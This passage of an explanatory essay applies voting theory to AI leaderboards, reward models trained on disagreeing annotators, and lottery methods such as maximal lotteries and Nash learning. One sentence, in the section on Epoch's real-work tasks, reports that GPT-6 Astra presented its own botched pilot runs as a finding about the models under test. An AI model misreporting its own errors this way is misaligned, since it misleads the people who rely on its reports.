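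Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5. Adding Llama-2 therefore moved Claude-3-Opus down one place on time, which worsened its average rank by a third of a place. GPT-3.5's place on time did not change. Such reversals occurred in 44 of the 57 subjects.

These models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones are far more capable. Newer models would give different counts, but cycles and reversals could still occur because they come from the method of combining results.

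### Diversity against stability

Zhang and Hardt (2024) had already studied such reversals in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treating each whole test as a voter. In one of their examples, nine tests rank three models, and then a fourth model, D, is added.

| Number of tests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A B C | A B D C |
| 3 | B C A | B D C A |
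| 2 | C A B | C A B D |

Before D joins, A and B each win ten comparisons and C wins seven. Afterwards, B wins 19, A 16, D 10 and C 9, so B leads alone, although the order of A, B and C on each test has not changed. D is worse than B on every test, so B's developer could have broken the tie by submitting a weaker version of the same model.

Mean scores are immune to this, because a model's average doesn't depend on which other models are listed, but they are sensitive to changes in the tests. Replacing some of the correct answers to a multiple-choice test with random ones moves all the scores towards the level of guessing. The order of the models should stay the same, but the gaps between them shrink, which has the same effect as reducing the test's weight. If three quarters of the answers to test 1 in the earlier example were random, X's lead there would shrink from 30 points to 7.5. Y's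 leads on the other two tests add up to 10, so Y would come first overall.

Zhang and Hardt measured how far such changes could move models in seven leaderboards that average scores and eleven that use win rates. Their measure of sensitivity is the largest change in rank that they could produce, on a scale from 0 to 1. They compared it with the diversity of the tests, defined as

1 − 12*S* / (*n*²(*m*³ − *m*)),

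where *n* is the number of tests and *m* the number of models. To find *S*, one adds up each model's ranks over all the tests, takes the difference between each total and the average total, and sums the squares. Diversity is 0 if all the tests rank the models identically, and 1 if every model has the same total. For the five voters of the first example, three with A B C and two with B C A, the totals are 9, 8 and 13, so *S* is 14 and diversity is 0.72.

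More diverse leaderboards were more sensitive. A leaderboard that repeated one test would score 0 on both diversity and sensitivity, and one whose tests ranked models at random would score 1 on both. None of the 18 leaderboards was less sensitive than a straight line between those two extremes would predict for its diversity.

Some of this trade-off is unavoidable. If all the tests agree, changing their weights can't alter the ranking, so a leaderboard can be stable simply because its tests are redundant. The sensitivity measure is based on the most damaging changes, and ordinary revisions to a leaderboard might affect the ranking much less. Choosing tests for the stability of the ranking they produce would be a mistake, since the most stable choice is a single test.

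### How much structure test results have

Zhang and Hardt apply Arrow's theorem to leaderboards that use only ranks. Gordienko and colleagues reply that the theorem does not apply directly, because it assumes that any combination of rankings can occur, while test results follow patterns. For example, accurate models are often slow, and two ways of counting correct answers usually agree.

Profiles can be single-peaked, as the three bears' preferences were, even when a different model comes first on each measurement. On questions about human ageing, GPT-4-1106 was the most accurate of three models, GPT-3.5 was the fastest and GPT-4-0613 gave the shortest answers. GPT-4-0613 was second on both accuracy and time, so the profile is single-peaked with that model in the middle of the line. It beats each of the other models on two of the three measurements.

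Gordienko and colleagues measured how common this is by combining their 83 selections of models with 42 sets of measurements, which gave 3,486 settings. In 1,426 of them (41%), the profile was single-peaked for all 57 subjects. This share depends somewhat on how ties between equal scores are broken, and it averaged 30% with random tie-breaking. Of the profiles for individual subjects, 69.1% were single-peaked, compared with 34.7% for random rankings of the same size. Pairwise majority produced a ranking for 93.7% of profiles, compared with 66.6% for random ones.

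Most of that regularity comes from measurements that are nearly the same. Four of the six measurements in these tests count correct answers, differing only in how much extra text or variation in format they allow. When a setting used only those four, the profile was single-peaked for all subjects in 411 of 415 cases. When it included time or length, the share fell to 1,015 of 3,071. The next table covers settings with three measurements and counts each subject separately.

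| Measurements | Single-peaked | Majority gives a ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Three of accuracy | 99.98% | 100% |
| Two of accuracy, one of time or length | 82.4% | 99.9% |
| One of accuracy, plus time and length | 39.8% | 80.8% |

Three random rankings of the same numbers of models would be single-peaked 46.1% of the time. So when the measurements really differ, these profiles are single-peaked less often than random ones. The reply works best for measurements that hardly conflict, where almost any method would give the same ranking.

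Other kinds of machine learning give similar results. One study compared seven classification methods on 80 datasets by accuracy, training time and prediction time. None of the datasets gave a single-peaked profile. Pairwise majority still produced a ranking for 40 of them, which is possible because single-peakedness is sufficient for a ranking but not necessary.

A separate argument for using one number is that models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analyses the results of 16 AI systems on a large collection of benchmarks. The first principal component, the weighted combination of results that captures the most variation, accounts for 67.1% of the variation in benchmark scores. Ho and colleagues' predictions account for about as much, an average of 71% of the variation in benchmarks with more than 25 scores.

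The share depends on how much averaging has already been done. For individual tasks, the first component accounts for only 32.0%. Averaging tasks into a benchmark cancels out much of what distinguishes them, so benchmark scores look more alike than task scores do. A common factor is also most useful for comparing weak models with strong ones. Models at the top of a leaderboard have nearly the same overall capability, so any differences between them must come mainly from variation that the common factor leaves out.

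### High index scores and failed tasks in November 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 were the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch also gave them and four other models tasks from its own work. Hong reports that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

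*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier round, published in October, that scored each model by the share of Epoch's requirements its work met. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely automate the task, but 65% is still a failure because a person would have to find and correct the mistakes. The tasks include graphic design and research planning. In one of them, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too low a limit on answer length, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

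An index sometimes misses a model's weaknesses because combining the benchmarks hides differences between their results, and sometimes because no benchmark measures the skills involved. Lee gives an example of the first problem in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, which splits the index by subject for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1.

| Model | Overall | Software engineering |
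|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | 167 |

GPT-6 Astra led overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed in software engineering. That difference is visible in the separate scores but not in the overall figure.

The failures on Epoch's own tasks more likely involve skills that the benchmarks do not measure. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks tend to consist of work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models to do well on them. A person has to judge whether a chart is cluttered or an experiment is badly planned. If no benchmark in the index tests that kind of work, no way of combining the benchmarks can show which model does it better. One could look for a combination of existing benchmarks that predicts the results on Epoch's tasks, but with only six models and dozens of benchmarks, some combination would almost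 certainly fit by chance.

Including tests of real work would not settle the order either, because the order depends on which work the tests cover. *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), from IBTimes UK, reports OpenAI's results on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional assignments with several steps. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points more than Fable 5.2 at about 5% of the cost per task, though its score covered all 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, also put GPT-6.2 Astra first on their 206 tasks from 11 fields, but found it poor at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect the best models to matter most, and criticise other benchmarks for choosing fields by their share of the economy, which is a different standard for judging which model is best.

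The choice of tests can change a lead even faster than new models can. *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, from the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, describes three versions of an index from the company Artificial Analysis, all published within about a week in 2026.

| Version | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.1 | 66 | 61 |
| 4.2 | 57 | 55 |
| 4.3 | 53 | 53 |

The second version added new tests and dropped one on which models had stopped improving. The third added tests of command-line work and of automating office tasks. Fable 5.1's five-point lead disappeared, although the models were the same. This is like changing who may vote in an election after seeing the ballots. Artificial Analysis had good reasons to replace outdated tests, but a reader who saw only the last version would not know that the tie depended on the choice of tests.

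### Rankings that leave gaps

A leaderboard could instead leave two models unranked relative to each other when the evidence conflicts. In *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, Rodemann and Blocher (2024) place one option above another only if it is better on at least one criterion and no worse on the rest, and otherwise leave the two unranked. This gives a partial ranking for each test problem. They then calculate how typical each ranking is of the whole collection, without merging them.

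Rodemann and Blocher tried this on three optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network during training, comparing their speed and final performance on eight problems. The most typical partial ranking scored 0.65 on their measure and the least typical 0.29. The least typical came from a network trained on the text of *War and Peace*, where the most basic optimizer beat two refinements of it. They suspect this is because the other seven problems use more modern kinds of network. An average would have hidden this exception, but the partial rankings show it, so the designer can decide whether the problem belongs in the collection.

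A disadvantage is that a partial ranking may order very few pairs of models. On formal logic, it would not order GPT-4, Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5 relative to one another, because each beats each of the others on at least one criterion. If criteria were independent and had no ties, one model would beat the other on every criterion in a quarter of pairs with three criteria, but in only about 3% with six.

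Gordienko and colleagues propose a compromise in which the leaderboard shows a full ranking if pairwise majority produces one. If it doesn't, but one model beats all the others, the leaderboard shows that winner. Otherwise it shows a shortlist, the smallest group in which every model beats every model outside it, and users choose from the shortlist by their own priorities. Of the 80 datasets in the comparison of classification methods, 40 had a full ranking, another 21 had a winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 had a shortlist that excluded at least one method. On formal logic, the shortlist would contain all three models, and someone who cared mainly about accuracy would pick GPT-4.

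Even a complete majority ranking can depend on which questions the test includes. When Gordienko and colleagues drew new samples from the MMLU questions and recalculated accuracy, time and length, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of samples on average, but the whole ranking stayed the same in only 75.6%.

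## Reward models trained on people who disagree

A leaderboard ranks whole language models, while a reward model ranks the responses that one language model could give. Developers then train that language model to produce the higher-ranked responses. The voters are usually people, called annotators, and each judges only a tiny part of the possible responses.

The standard procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. An annotator reads a prompt and two possible responses, usually written by a language model, and picks the better one. Many annotators do this for many prompts. Developers fit the reward model to these judgements. The reward model is typically a language model whose last layer outputs a score for a prompt and response instead of text. Developers then train the original language model to give responses with higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from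 its earlier behaviour.

Fitting the reward model combines the annotators' opinions. Its inputs do not include who made each judgement, so disagreement between two annotators looks the same as carelessness by one. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this makes annotators interchangeable and treats their conflicts as noisy observations of one shared opinion.

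### How the fit becomes a Borda count

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers response *y* to response *z* depends only on the difference between their scores:

1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)))).

This is the curve that the Epoch Capabilities Index uses for benchmark scores, with a slope of 1. The loss for a single judgement is

ln(1 + e^(−(winner's score − loser's score))).

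The loss for each comparison is 0.69 if the scores are equal, 0.13 if the winner leads by two points and 2.13 if it trails by two. Fitting means finding the scores with the lowest total loss.

To see how this handles disagreement, suppose that there is unlimited data and that every response can have any score, whatever the others have. If we raise the score of *y* slightly, the loss changes in proportion to the average, over the responses *z* that *y* could meet, of

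(predicted share preferring *y* to *z*) − (actual share preferring *y* to *z*).

If this average is negative, the model predicts too little support for *y*, and raising its score would reduce the loss, while if the average is positive, lowering the score would. At the minimum of the loss the average must therefore be zero, so each response's average predicted support equals its average actual support, which is its Borda score. All the responses are compared against the same set of responses, so a higher fitted score always means higher average predicted support. The fitted scores therefore rank the responses by Borda score.

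Ernst Zermelo found the equality between predicted and actual support in 1929, and several later authors rediscovered it, all assuming that the Bradley–Terry model was true. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed what the equality means for reward models when that assumption fails because annotators want different things. The paper also allows for a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't change the ranking.

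The five voters from the first example can serve as annotators. Three rank the responses A > B > C and two rank them B > C > A. If all pairs are equally common and A's score is set to 0, the best fit gives B a score of 0.31 and C a score of −1.24.

| Comparison | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42.4% |
| B over C | 100% | 82.4% |
| C over A | 40% | 22.4% |

The reward model predicts that 58% of annotators prefer B to A, but 60% actually prefer A. Average support still matches. B's is 70% in both columns, since (57.6 + 82.4)/2 = (40 + 100)/2. The predictions for A over B, B over C, and C over A are all too low by 17.6 points. These errors are the cyclic part of the disagreement, which no set of scores can reproduce.

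B's lead over A is small, but the last stage of training can enlarge it. In an idealised version of that stage, the trained language model gives each response with a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(*βr*), where *r* is the score and *β* sets how strongly training favours high scores. In the table, the original model gives the three responses equally often.

| *β* | A | B | C |
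|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| 5 | 18% | 82% | under 0.1% |
| 10 | 4.5% | 95.5% | under 0.1% |

With strong training, the response that most annotators like best almost disappears. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda score's main tendency is to favour widely acceptable responses, which benefits B. They repeat an old criticism that the score favours bland options over distinctive ones. Annotators, like voters, can also exploit the rule by misreporting their preferences.

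Preferences can also conflict because annotators judge by different criteria. In a public dataset from Anthropic, some annotators chose the more helpful of two responses and others chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part of the dataset and on the whole. They tested these models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer, by checking whether the harmful answer scored higher than a safe one.

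| Comparisons used | Harmful answer scores higher | Agreement with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness, but it scored the harmful answer higher in a quarter of cases. A successful jailbreak produces an answer that is both helpful and harmful, and the combined data did not record which standard each annotator applied. High marks for helpfulness could therefore outweigh low marks for harmlessness.

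### Majority labels and the choice of comparisons

The Borda result assumes that the data preserve the size of each majority. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers first reduce the judgements on each pair to one label by majority vote. A win by 60% then counts as much as a unanimous one, and the fit ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. This is Copeland's rule. In the five-annotator example A wins two contests, B one and C none, so A comes first. (The fit needs a penalty on large scores here, because wider gaps between the scores would always reduce the loss.)

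So using majority labels can change whether A or B wins, even though it looks like data cleaning. Majority labels make sense if the minority judgements are mistakes, but if they are opinions, the labels discard the only evidence that two of the five annotators disagree.

The Borda result also depends on which responses the developers sample for comparison, because average support is an average over that sample. Against C, B has 40 percentage points more support than A. Against A and B themselves, it has 10 points less, counting a response's support against itself as 50%. If C makes up a share *c* of the sample, B therefore has the higher average only if

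0.4*c* > 0.1(1 − *c*),

which means that *c* must be more than 20%. In an equal sample of the three responses, C's share is a third and B wins. If C made up a tenth of the sample, A would win, with no change in anyone's opinion. This is the Borda score's familiar violation of independence, but a language model can generate an endless supply of responses, so there is no natural list of candidates to fall back on.

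### Near-duplicates

The sample is especially arbitrary because several responses to a prompt may give the same answer in slightly different words, and how many do depends on the language model that wrote them.

Suppose the sample contains A, B and C once each, plus three paraphrases of A that annotators like exactly as much as the original. C's share falls from a third to a sixth, and A overtakes B. If the model had instead produced three paraphrases of B, C's share would fall by the same amount, so A would still overtake B.

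Developers can delete exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to define. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, propose a requirement that covers them. If a new response is close enough to an existing one, the two should get nearly the same score, and the scores of all other responses should hardly change. They prove that the standard method fails this requirement and suggest a change to the loss that meets it.

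The method represents each response as a point in space, with similar responses close together. It weights each response by the share of the space that lies nearer to that response than to any other. It then multiplies the loss for each comparison by the weights of both responses.

For example, let the space be a line from 0 to 1, with A at 0.2, B at 0.5 and C at 0.9. The boundaries between them are halfway, at 0.35 and 0.7, so A and B each have a weight of 0.35 and C has 0.30. C's weight is above 20%, so B comes first. Now add paraphrases of A at 0.19, 0.21 and 0.22. The four versions of A have a combined weight of 0.36, B's weight falls to 0.34, and C's stays at 0.30. B still comes first, but without the weights A would have.

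The proof requires annotators' preferences to change only gradually across the space of responses. Procaccia and colleagues also tried the method on answers to a single prompt, with language models as the annotators. Adding near-duplicate answers changed the standard reward model's scores significantly more than the weighted model's.

The method still needs someone to decide which responses are close. If a different way of representing text put B at 0.75, the boundary between B and C would move to 0.825. C's weight would fall to 0.175, and A would come first. A response that resembles no other can also get a large weight, because the space around it is empty. Weights based on distance may be better than weights based on the number of paraphrases, but both are choices about whose comparisons matter.

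### How likely are cycles?

Weights and labels affect which ranking a reward model produces, but no reward model can agree with every majority in a cycle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that under a probabilistic model of preferences, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast.

Suppose, for example, that each annotator ranks all the responses independently, with every ranking equally likely. Any 99 responses can be divided into 33 separate groups of three. With three annotators, each group has a 5.6% chance of forming a cycle, as in the earlier calculation for random ballots. The groups are independent, so the chance that none of them forms a cycle is 0.944^33, or about 15%. With a very large number of annotators, the chance for each group is 8.8%, and the chance of no cycle in any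 group falls to about 5%. These figures leave out every set of three that takes responses from different groups, so the true chance of avoiding a cycle is lower still.

In this calculation, the chance of a cycle depends much more on the number of responses than on the number of annotators. With three responses, it stays below 9% however many annotators there are.

Random rankings produce far more cycles than real electorates do. But a thousand responses to a prompt contain about 166 million sets of three, and even at the rate found in the surveys of voters, 5 in 8,099, roughly 100,000 of those sets would be cycles, though responses are unlikely to behave exactly like political parties.

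Nearly every large set of responses therefore quite plausibly contains a cycle somewhere, and we can infer little from this about how good the reward model is. If the cycle involves three responses that annotators consider almost equal, it hardly matters which gets the highest score. A cycle among the best responses, with a large majority behind each preference, would be much more serious. To judge the damage, we need to know how strong the cycles are and where they occur.

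### When everyone prefers one response and the score does not

The failures described so far come from voting theory and would remain even with unlimited data and the freedom to set each response's score independently. Real reward models have a further problem because they calculate every score from the same parameters. This lets them score responses that no annotator has seen, but it also means that the scores can't be set independently.

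Of two responses, a reward model can give the lower score to the one that every annotator prefers. This violates the unanimity condition, which the Borda score always satisfies. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) prove in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that this can happen when the model scores each response by adding up a fixed list of features with fitted weights.

Another example of the same idea has two features and four responses. Sixty percent of annotators value a response at twice its first feature plus its second. The other 40% care only that the first feature is as low as possible.

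| Response | First feature | Second feature | Value to first group | Value to second group | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 100 | 0 | 200 | −100 | 0.489 |
| Z | 60 | 60 | 180 | −60 | 0.331 |
| W | −1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −0.003 |
| X | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Everyone prefers W to X, but the Bradley–Terry fit ranks W last. It gives the first feature a weight of about 0.0049 and the second about 0.0006, so W scores slightly lower than X. If each response could have its own score, W would tie with Y for first place, because W has 40% support against Y, 40% against Z and 100% against X.

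The weights depend mainly on the comparisons that involve Y or Z, because those responses differ greatly from the others. Annotators disagree about all of these comparisons, but 60% favour the response with more of the first feature, so that feature gets a positive weight. W has slightly less of it than X. Giving W a clear lead of one point would require a weight of about a third on the second feature. Z would then lead X by 20 points, and the loss would be enormous on the labels from the 40% of annotators who prefer X to Z. The unanimous comparison has little influence because W and X are so similar.

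Ge and colleagues show that a wide class of loss functions, including Bradley–Terry and the other usual ones, can violate unanimity. These losses can also fail to reproduce the majority ranking even when the features allow it. Using only the majority label for each pair fixes the second failure but not the first. A majority label doesn't distinguish a unanimous preference from a narrow one, and they prove that every rule that uses only these labels can violate unanimity when scores must be weighted sums of features.

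They also construct a rule that avoids both failures. It considers only rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Of the responses that come first in at least one of these rankings, it picks the one with the most head-to-head wins, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. This shows that the features don't make it impossible to respect unanimous preferences. But the rule works on a fixed list of responses and requires the majority preference for every pair, which makes it hard to use in ordinary training.

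A more flexible function does not necessarily solve the problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) shows that unanimity can still fail if the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree. It can also fail for neural networks with one hidden layer of any width, if the size of their parameters is limited. In each case, the counterexample contains enough responses to use up the function's flexibility.

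How much this matters depends on who the voters are. Hundreds of annotators will rarely all agree about a pair of responses. Hollender and Kraiczy are more concerned with methods such as Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model compares responses according to written principles. If the voters are three principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, they will often all favour the same response, and a reward model that scores the other one higher is hard to defend.

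### Changing the comparisons instead of the loss

Hollender and Kraiczy's fix keeps the usual training method and changes the data. The difference between two responses' features gives each comparison a direction and a length. In the example, the difference between Y and X has a length of 100, while that between W and X has a length of about 3. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that if the comparisons point equally often in every direction, all have the same length, and at least two voters differ, then weighted-sum scores always respect unanimity, even for pairs that were not in the data.

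The reward model's weights also form a direction, as do the weights each voter puts on the features. When comparisons are spread evenly, a voter's loss depends only on the size of the model's weights and the angle between the model's direction and the voter's, and a smaller angle means a smaller loss. If the fitted weights ranked a pair in the opposite order to every voter, we could turn the model's direction towards the response the voters prefer, without changing the size of the weights, bringing it closer to every voter's direction at once. This would reduce every voter's loss, so the original weights could not have been the best fit.

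Developers can make the lengths equal by dividing each difference by its length. In the example, this alone puts W above X. It also moves Z above Y, although 60% of annotators prefer Y. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that their ideal data can't guarantee agreement with majorities either, and they doubt that it should. Many people would prefer a compromise when 51% of voters favour one direction and 49% another, but strict majority rule requires the score to follow the 51% completely, and to switch completely if a few voters change sides.

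Spreading the directions evenly is harder, because it may require new comparisons or much heavier weights on rare ones. In general, neither equal lengths nor evenly spread directions are enough on their own. Hollender and Kraiczy give an example with two voter groups in which the directions are uniform but the lengths vary with direction, and unanimity fails. The theorem also covers only weighted sums, so it offers no guarantee for a reward model whose features change during training.

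### What the representation merges

A reward model also loses any preference between two responses with the same features, because it must give them the same score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) measures this loss separately from the loss caused by conflicting preferences.

They start from the lowest loss that any predictor could achieve if it knew the exact share of annotators on each side of every pair. A reward model's excess loss is the amount by which it exceeds this minimum. Dong and colleagues prove that it is the sum of two parts:

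- The embedding loss comes from merging. It compares the actual shares with the averages that remain when responses with the same features count as one.
- The agreement cost comes from using scores. It compares those averages with the shares that the scores predict.

In their example, three responses with the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) form a cycle. Two thirds of annotators prefer the first to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first.

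A reward model that uses only the first feature can't distinguish the first response from the third. Together, they beat the second response in half of the judgements, because one of them beats it in two thirds and the other in one third. Equal scores fit these averages perfectly, so the agreement cost is zero and all the excess loss is embedding loss. A reward model that uses both features distinguishes all three responses, so it has no embedding loss. But the preferences among the three form a cycle, so the best the model can do is still to give equal scores, and all the excess loss is agreement cost.

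The total is about 0.038 per comparison in both cases, if a response can also be compared with itself. The extra feature makes the conflict visible but doesn't make the predictions better or worse.

Dong and colleagues argue that richer features generally reduce the embedding loss and increase the agreement cost, so a reward model may do best with an intermediate number of dimensions in its representation. They tested this on artificial data, ratings of jokes (the Jester dataset), people's rankings of types of sushi, and human judgements of chatbot answers from the MT-Bench benchmark. As they added dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. For the artificial data, the jokes and the sushi, the total of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. For MT-Bench, they conclude only that the total may have such a minimum.

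The movement of the two parts is convincing, but the conclusion about the total needs qualifying. If a finer representation only splits groups that a coarser one merged, it can copy the coarser one's scores by giving every response in a former group the same score, so the lowest total loss it can reach is never higher. If the measured total rises, the cause must be something else, such as a fit that stopped before finding the best scores, a restriction on which scores are allowed, or a representation that rearranges the groups instead of splitting them. These can all happen in practice. Limited data are another reason to avoid too many features, but conflict among annotators alone doesn't make a richer representation worse.

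The split is useful because the two parts call for different remedies. Better features can reduce the embedding loss, but removing the agreement cost requires something other than a single score. The agreement cost can arise even without a majority cycle, as it does for the five annotators.

Developers often adjust the features and the scores together, but this may not find a good balance. Dong and colleagues also studied repeated rounds in which the language model moves towards high-scoring responses and the reward model is refitted to the new responses. They prove that neither source of loss is guaranteed to shrink from one round to the next. In ten rounds on artificial data, the total excess loss grew.

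### When one score is enough

A single score works well when annotators share an opinion and differ only through mistakes. Suppose everyone ranks three responses in the order A, B, C, but each judgement has a 10% chance of being wrong. The majority for each pair is then 90%, and the fitted scores are about 3.3 for A, 1.6 for B and 0 for C. The Borda score, pairwise majority and Copeland's rule all give the same order, so it doesn't matter which of them the training method resembles. Combining many judgements cancels out errors, and a shared function can extend the result to new responses. Halpern and colleagues say that these methods have been successful on tasks where evaluators largely agree.

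Some real disagreement is also harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider annotators whose value for each response is the average value plus a personal deviation. If the deviations are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, then under mild conditions the fitted scores rank the responses by average value. A reward model could therefore handle differences of taste that are about equally large for all responses.

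The condition fails when some responses are more divisive than others. In the five-annotator example, suppose the three who favour A value it at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, while the other two value A at 0, B at 2 and C at 1. The averages are 6 for A, 1.4 for B and 0.4 for C. In every pair, the majority prefers the response with the higher average, but the reward model puts B first. Opinions of A vary much more than opinions of B or C, and comparisons do not record the size of these differences.

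Developers can check a reward model by comparing its predictions with the actual shares, if they have enough judgements on the same pairs. A prediction that 58% prefer B when only 40% do would be a clear sign of a problem. But accurate predictions don't prove that people agree. In the population divided between A B C and C B A, half the annotators want the reverse of what the other half want, yet a reward model that gives all three options equal scores predicts every share exactly, because every pair splits evenly.

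## Lotteries, ensembles and distributions in place of one score

Unlike most elections, which fill one seat, a language model answers millions of requests and can give different answers on different occasions or to different people. Its developers therefore don't have to settle every disagreement with one score. One method from voting theory is to choose among the answers at random, with carefully set probabilities.

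### Maximal lotteries

Two players could play a game in which each names an option without seeing the other's choice, and the player whose option loses the head-to-head vote pays the other a dollar for every vote in the margin. With Condorcet's three voters, this game is rock, paper, scissors. A player who always names A loses a dollar each time to an opponent who names C. A player who picks one of the three options at random, with equal chances, breaks even on average whatever the opponent does.

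A maximal lottery assigns a probability to each option so that no other lottery beats it in expected majority margin. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984. John von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that at least one such lottery always exists.

If three options form a cycle with unequal margins, each option's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The table shows these probabilities for the cycle in the Minneapolis council race, where Arab beat Gordon, Gordon beat Worlobah, and Worlobah beat Arab.

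| Candidate | Margin between the other two | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Worlobah | 225 | 72% |
| Arab | 73 | 23% |
| Gordon | 15 | 5% |

An opponent who always names Arab gains 225 dollars when the lottery picks Gordon and loses 15 dollars when it picks Worlobah. The lottery is 15 times as likely to pick Worlobah, so the opponent's gains and losses cancel on average.

Surprisingly, the lottery gives most of the probability to Worlobah, the candidate Kemeny's rule puts last. Kemeny's rule overrules only the smallest of the three majorities, Worlobah's over Arab, which gives the order Arab, Gordon, Worlobah. The lottery favours Worlobah because choosing Arab every time would risk losing to Worlobah, even though the margin is just 15 votes among roughly 10,000. The lottery is also unstable here, because eight changed ballots would have made Arab the Condorcet winner, who would then get all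 the probability.

A maximal lottery reflects disagreement only when there is a cycle or a tie. It selects A every time if 51% of people prefer A to B, and it does the same for the five annotators, three of whom rank the options A B C and two B C A. In the mixed and divided populations, all the margins are zero, so every lottery is maximal and the rule gives no guidance.

An exact copy of a response does no harm, but Halpern and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey that a near-copy can change the lottery, however close it is. Suppose 51% of people prefer response A to response B, so the lottery always selects A. Someone then adds a slightly reworded A, which loses to B by 51% to 49% but which 60% of people prefer to the original A. The three responses now form a cycle, and B's probability jumps from zero to 83%. The lottery counts the full margin between the two wordings, even if nobody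 cares much about the difference.

### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) applies the same kind of game to whole language models. Each player chooses a version of the model, which assigns a probability to every response to every prompt. Each player tries to maximize the chance that annotators prefer its version's response to its opponent's, averaged over prompts. Training aims for a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could do better by changing only its own version. With one prompt, a short list of responses and no other constraints, the equilibrium is a maximal lottery.

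The method uses annotators' comparisons to learn a function that takes two responses and predicts the share of annotators who prefer the first. Because it doesn't reduce each response to a single score, it can represent cyclic preferences.

The game has too many possible responses to solve directly, so developers approximate the solution by self-play, in which the model's responses compete against responses from other versions of itself. In Munos and colleagues' main algorithm, the opponent is a blend of the current model and the original one. Munos and colleagues also penalise drift from the original model, and prove that the resulting game has exactly one equilibrium. They tried the method on text summarisation.

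### Two populations that comparisons cannot tell apart

Even with unlimited comparisons, neither Nash learning nor a reward model can always find the response with the highest average value. To see why, suppose that each person values every response between 0 and 1 and sometimes makes mistakes. The chance that a person chooses X over Y is

1 / (1 + e^(−*η*(value of X − value of Y))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model, applied to each person separately. *η* measures how strongly a person's choices depend on differences in value. When *η* is 4.6, someone who values X at 1 and Y at 0 chooses X 99% of the time. The next table describes two populations with this *η*.

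| Population | Share of people | Value of X | Value of Y | Chance of choosing X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30% | 1 | 0 | 99% |
| First | 70% | 0 | 0.195 | 29% |
| Second | 30% | 0 | 1 | 1% |
| Second | 70% | 0.195 | 0 | 71% |

X wins 50% of comparisons in both populations (0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.29 in the first and 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.7 × 0.71 in the second). But in the first population X has an average value of 0.30 and Y has 0.136, and in the second the two averages are swapped.

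People in the smaller group have preferences about five times as strong as the others', but their choices are only 2.3 times as far from an even split (49 percentage points compared with 21). Choice rates level off as preferences get stronger because nobody can choose a response more than 100% of the time.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank options by their average value to people using only comparisons that don't record who made them. They imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US aid for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention them less. This is slightly better for most users and much worse for the students who need the money.

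### How much welfare a rule can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this kind of damage by a rule's distortion. For each population, they divide the average value of the best response by the average value of what the rule selects when given unlimited comparisons. The distortion is the highest possible ratio across all populations.

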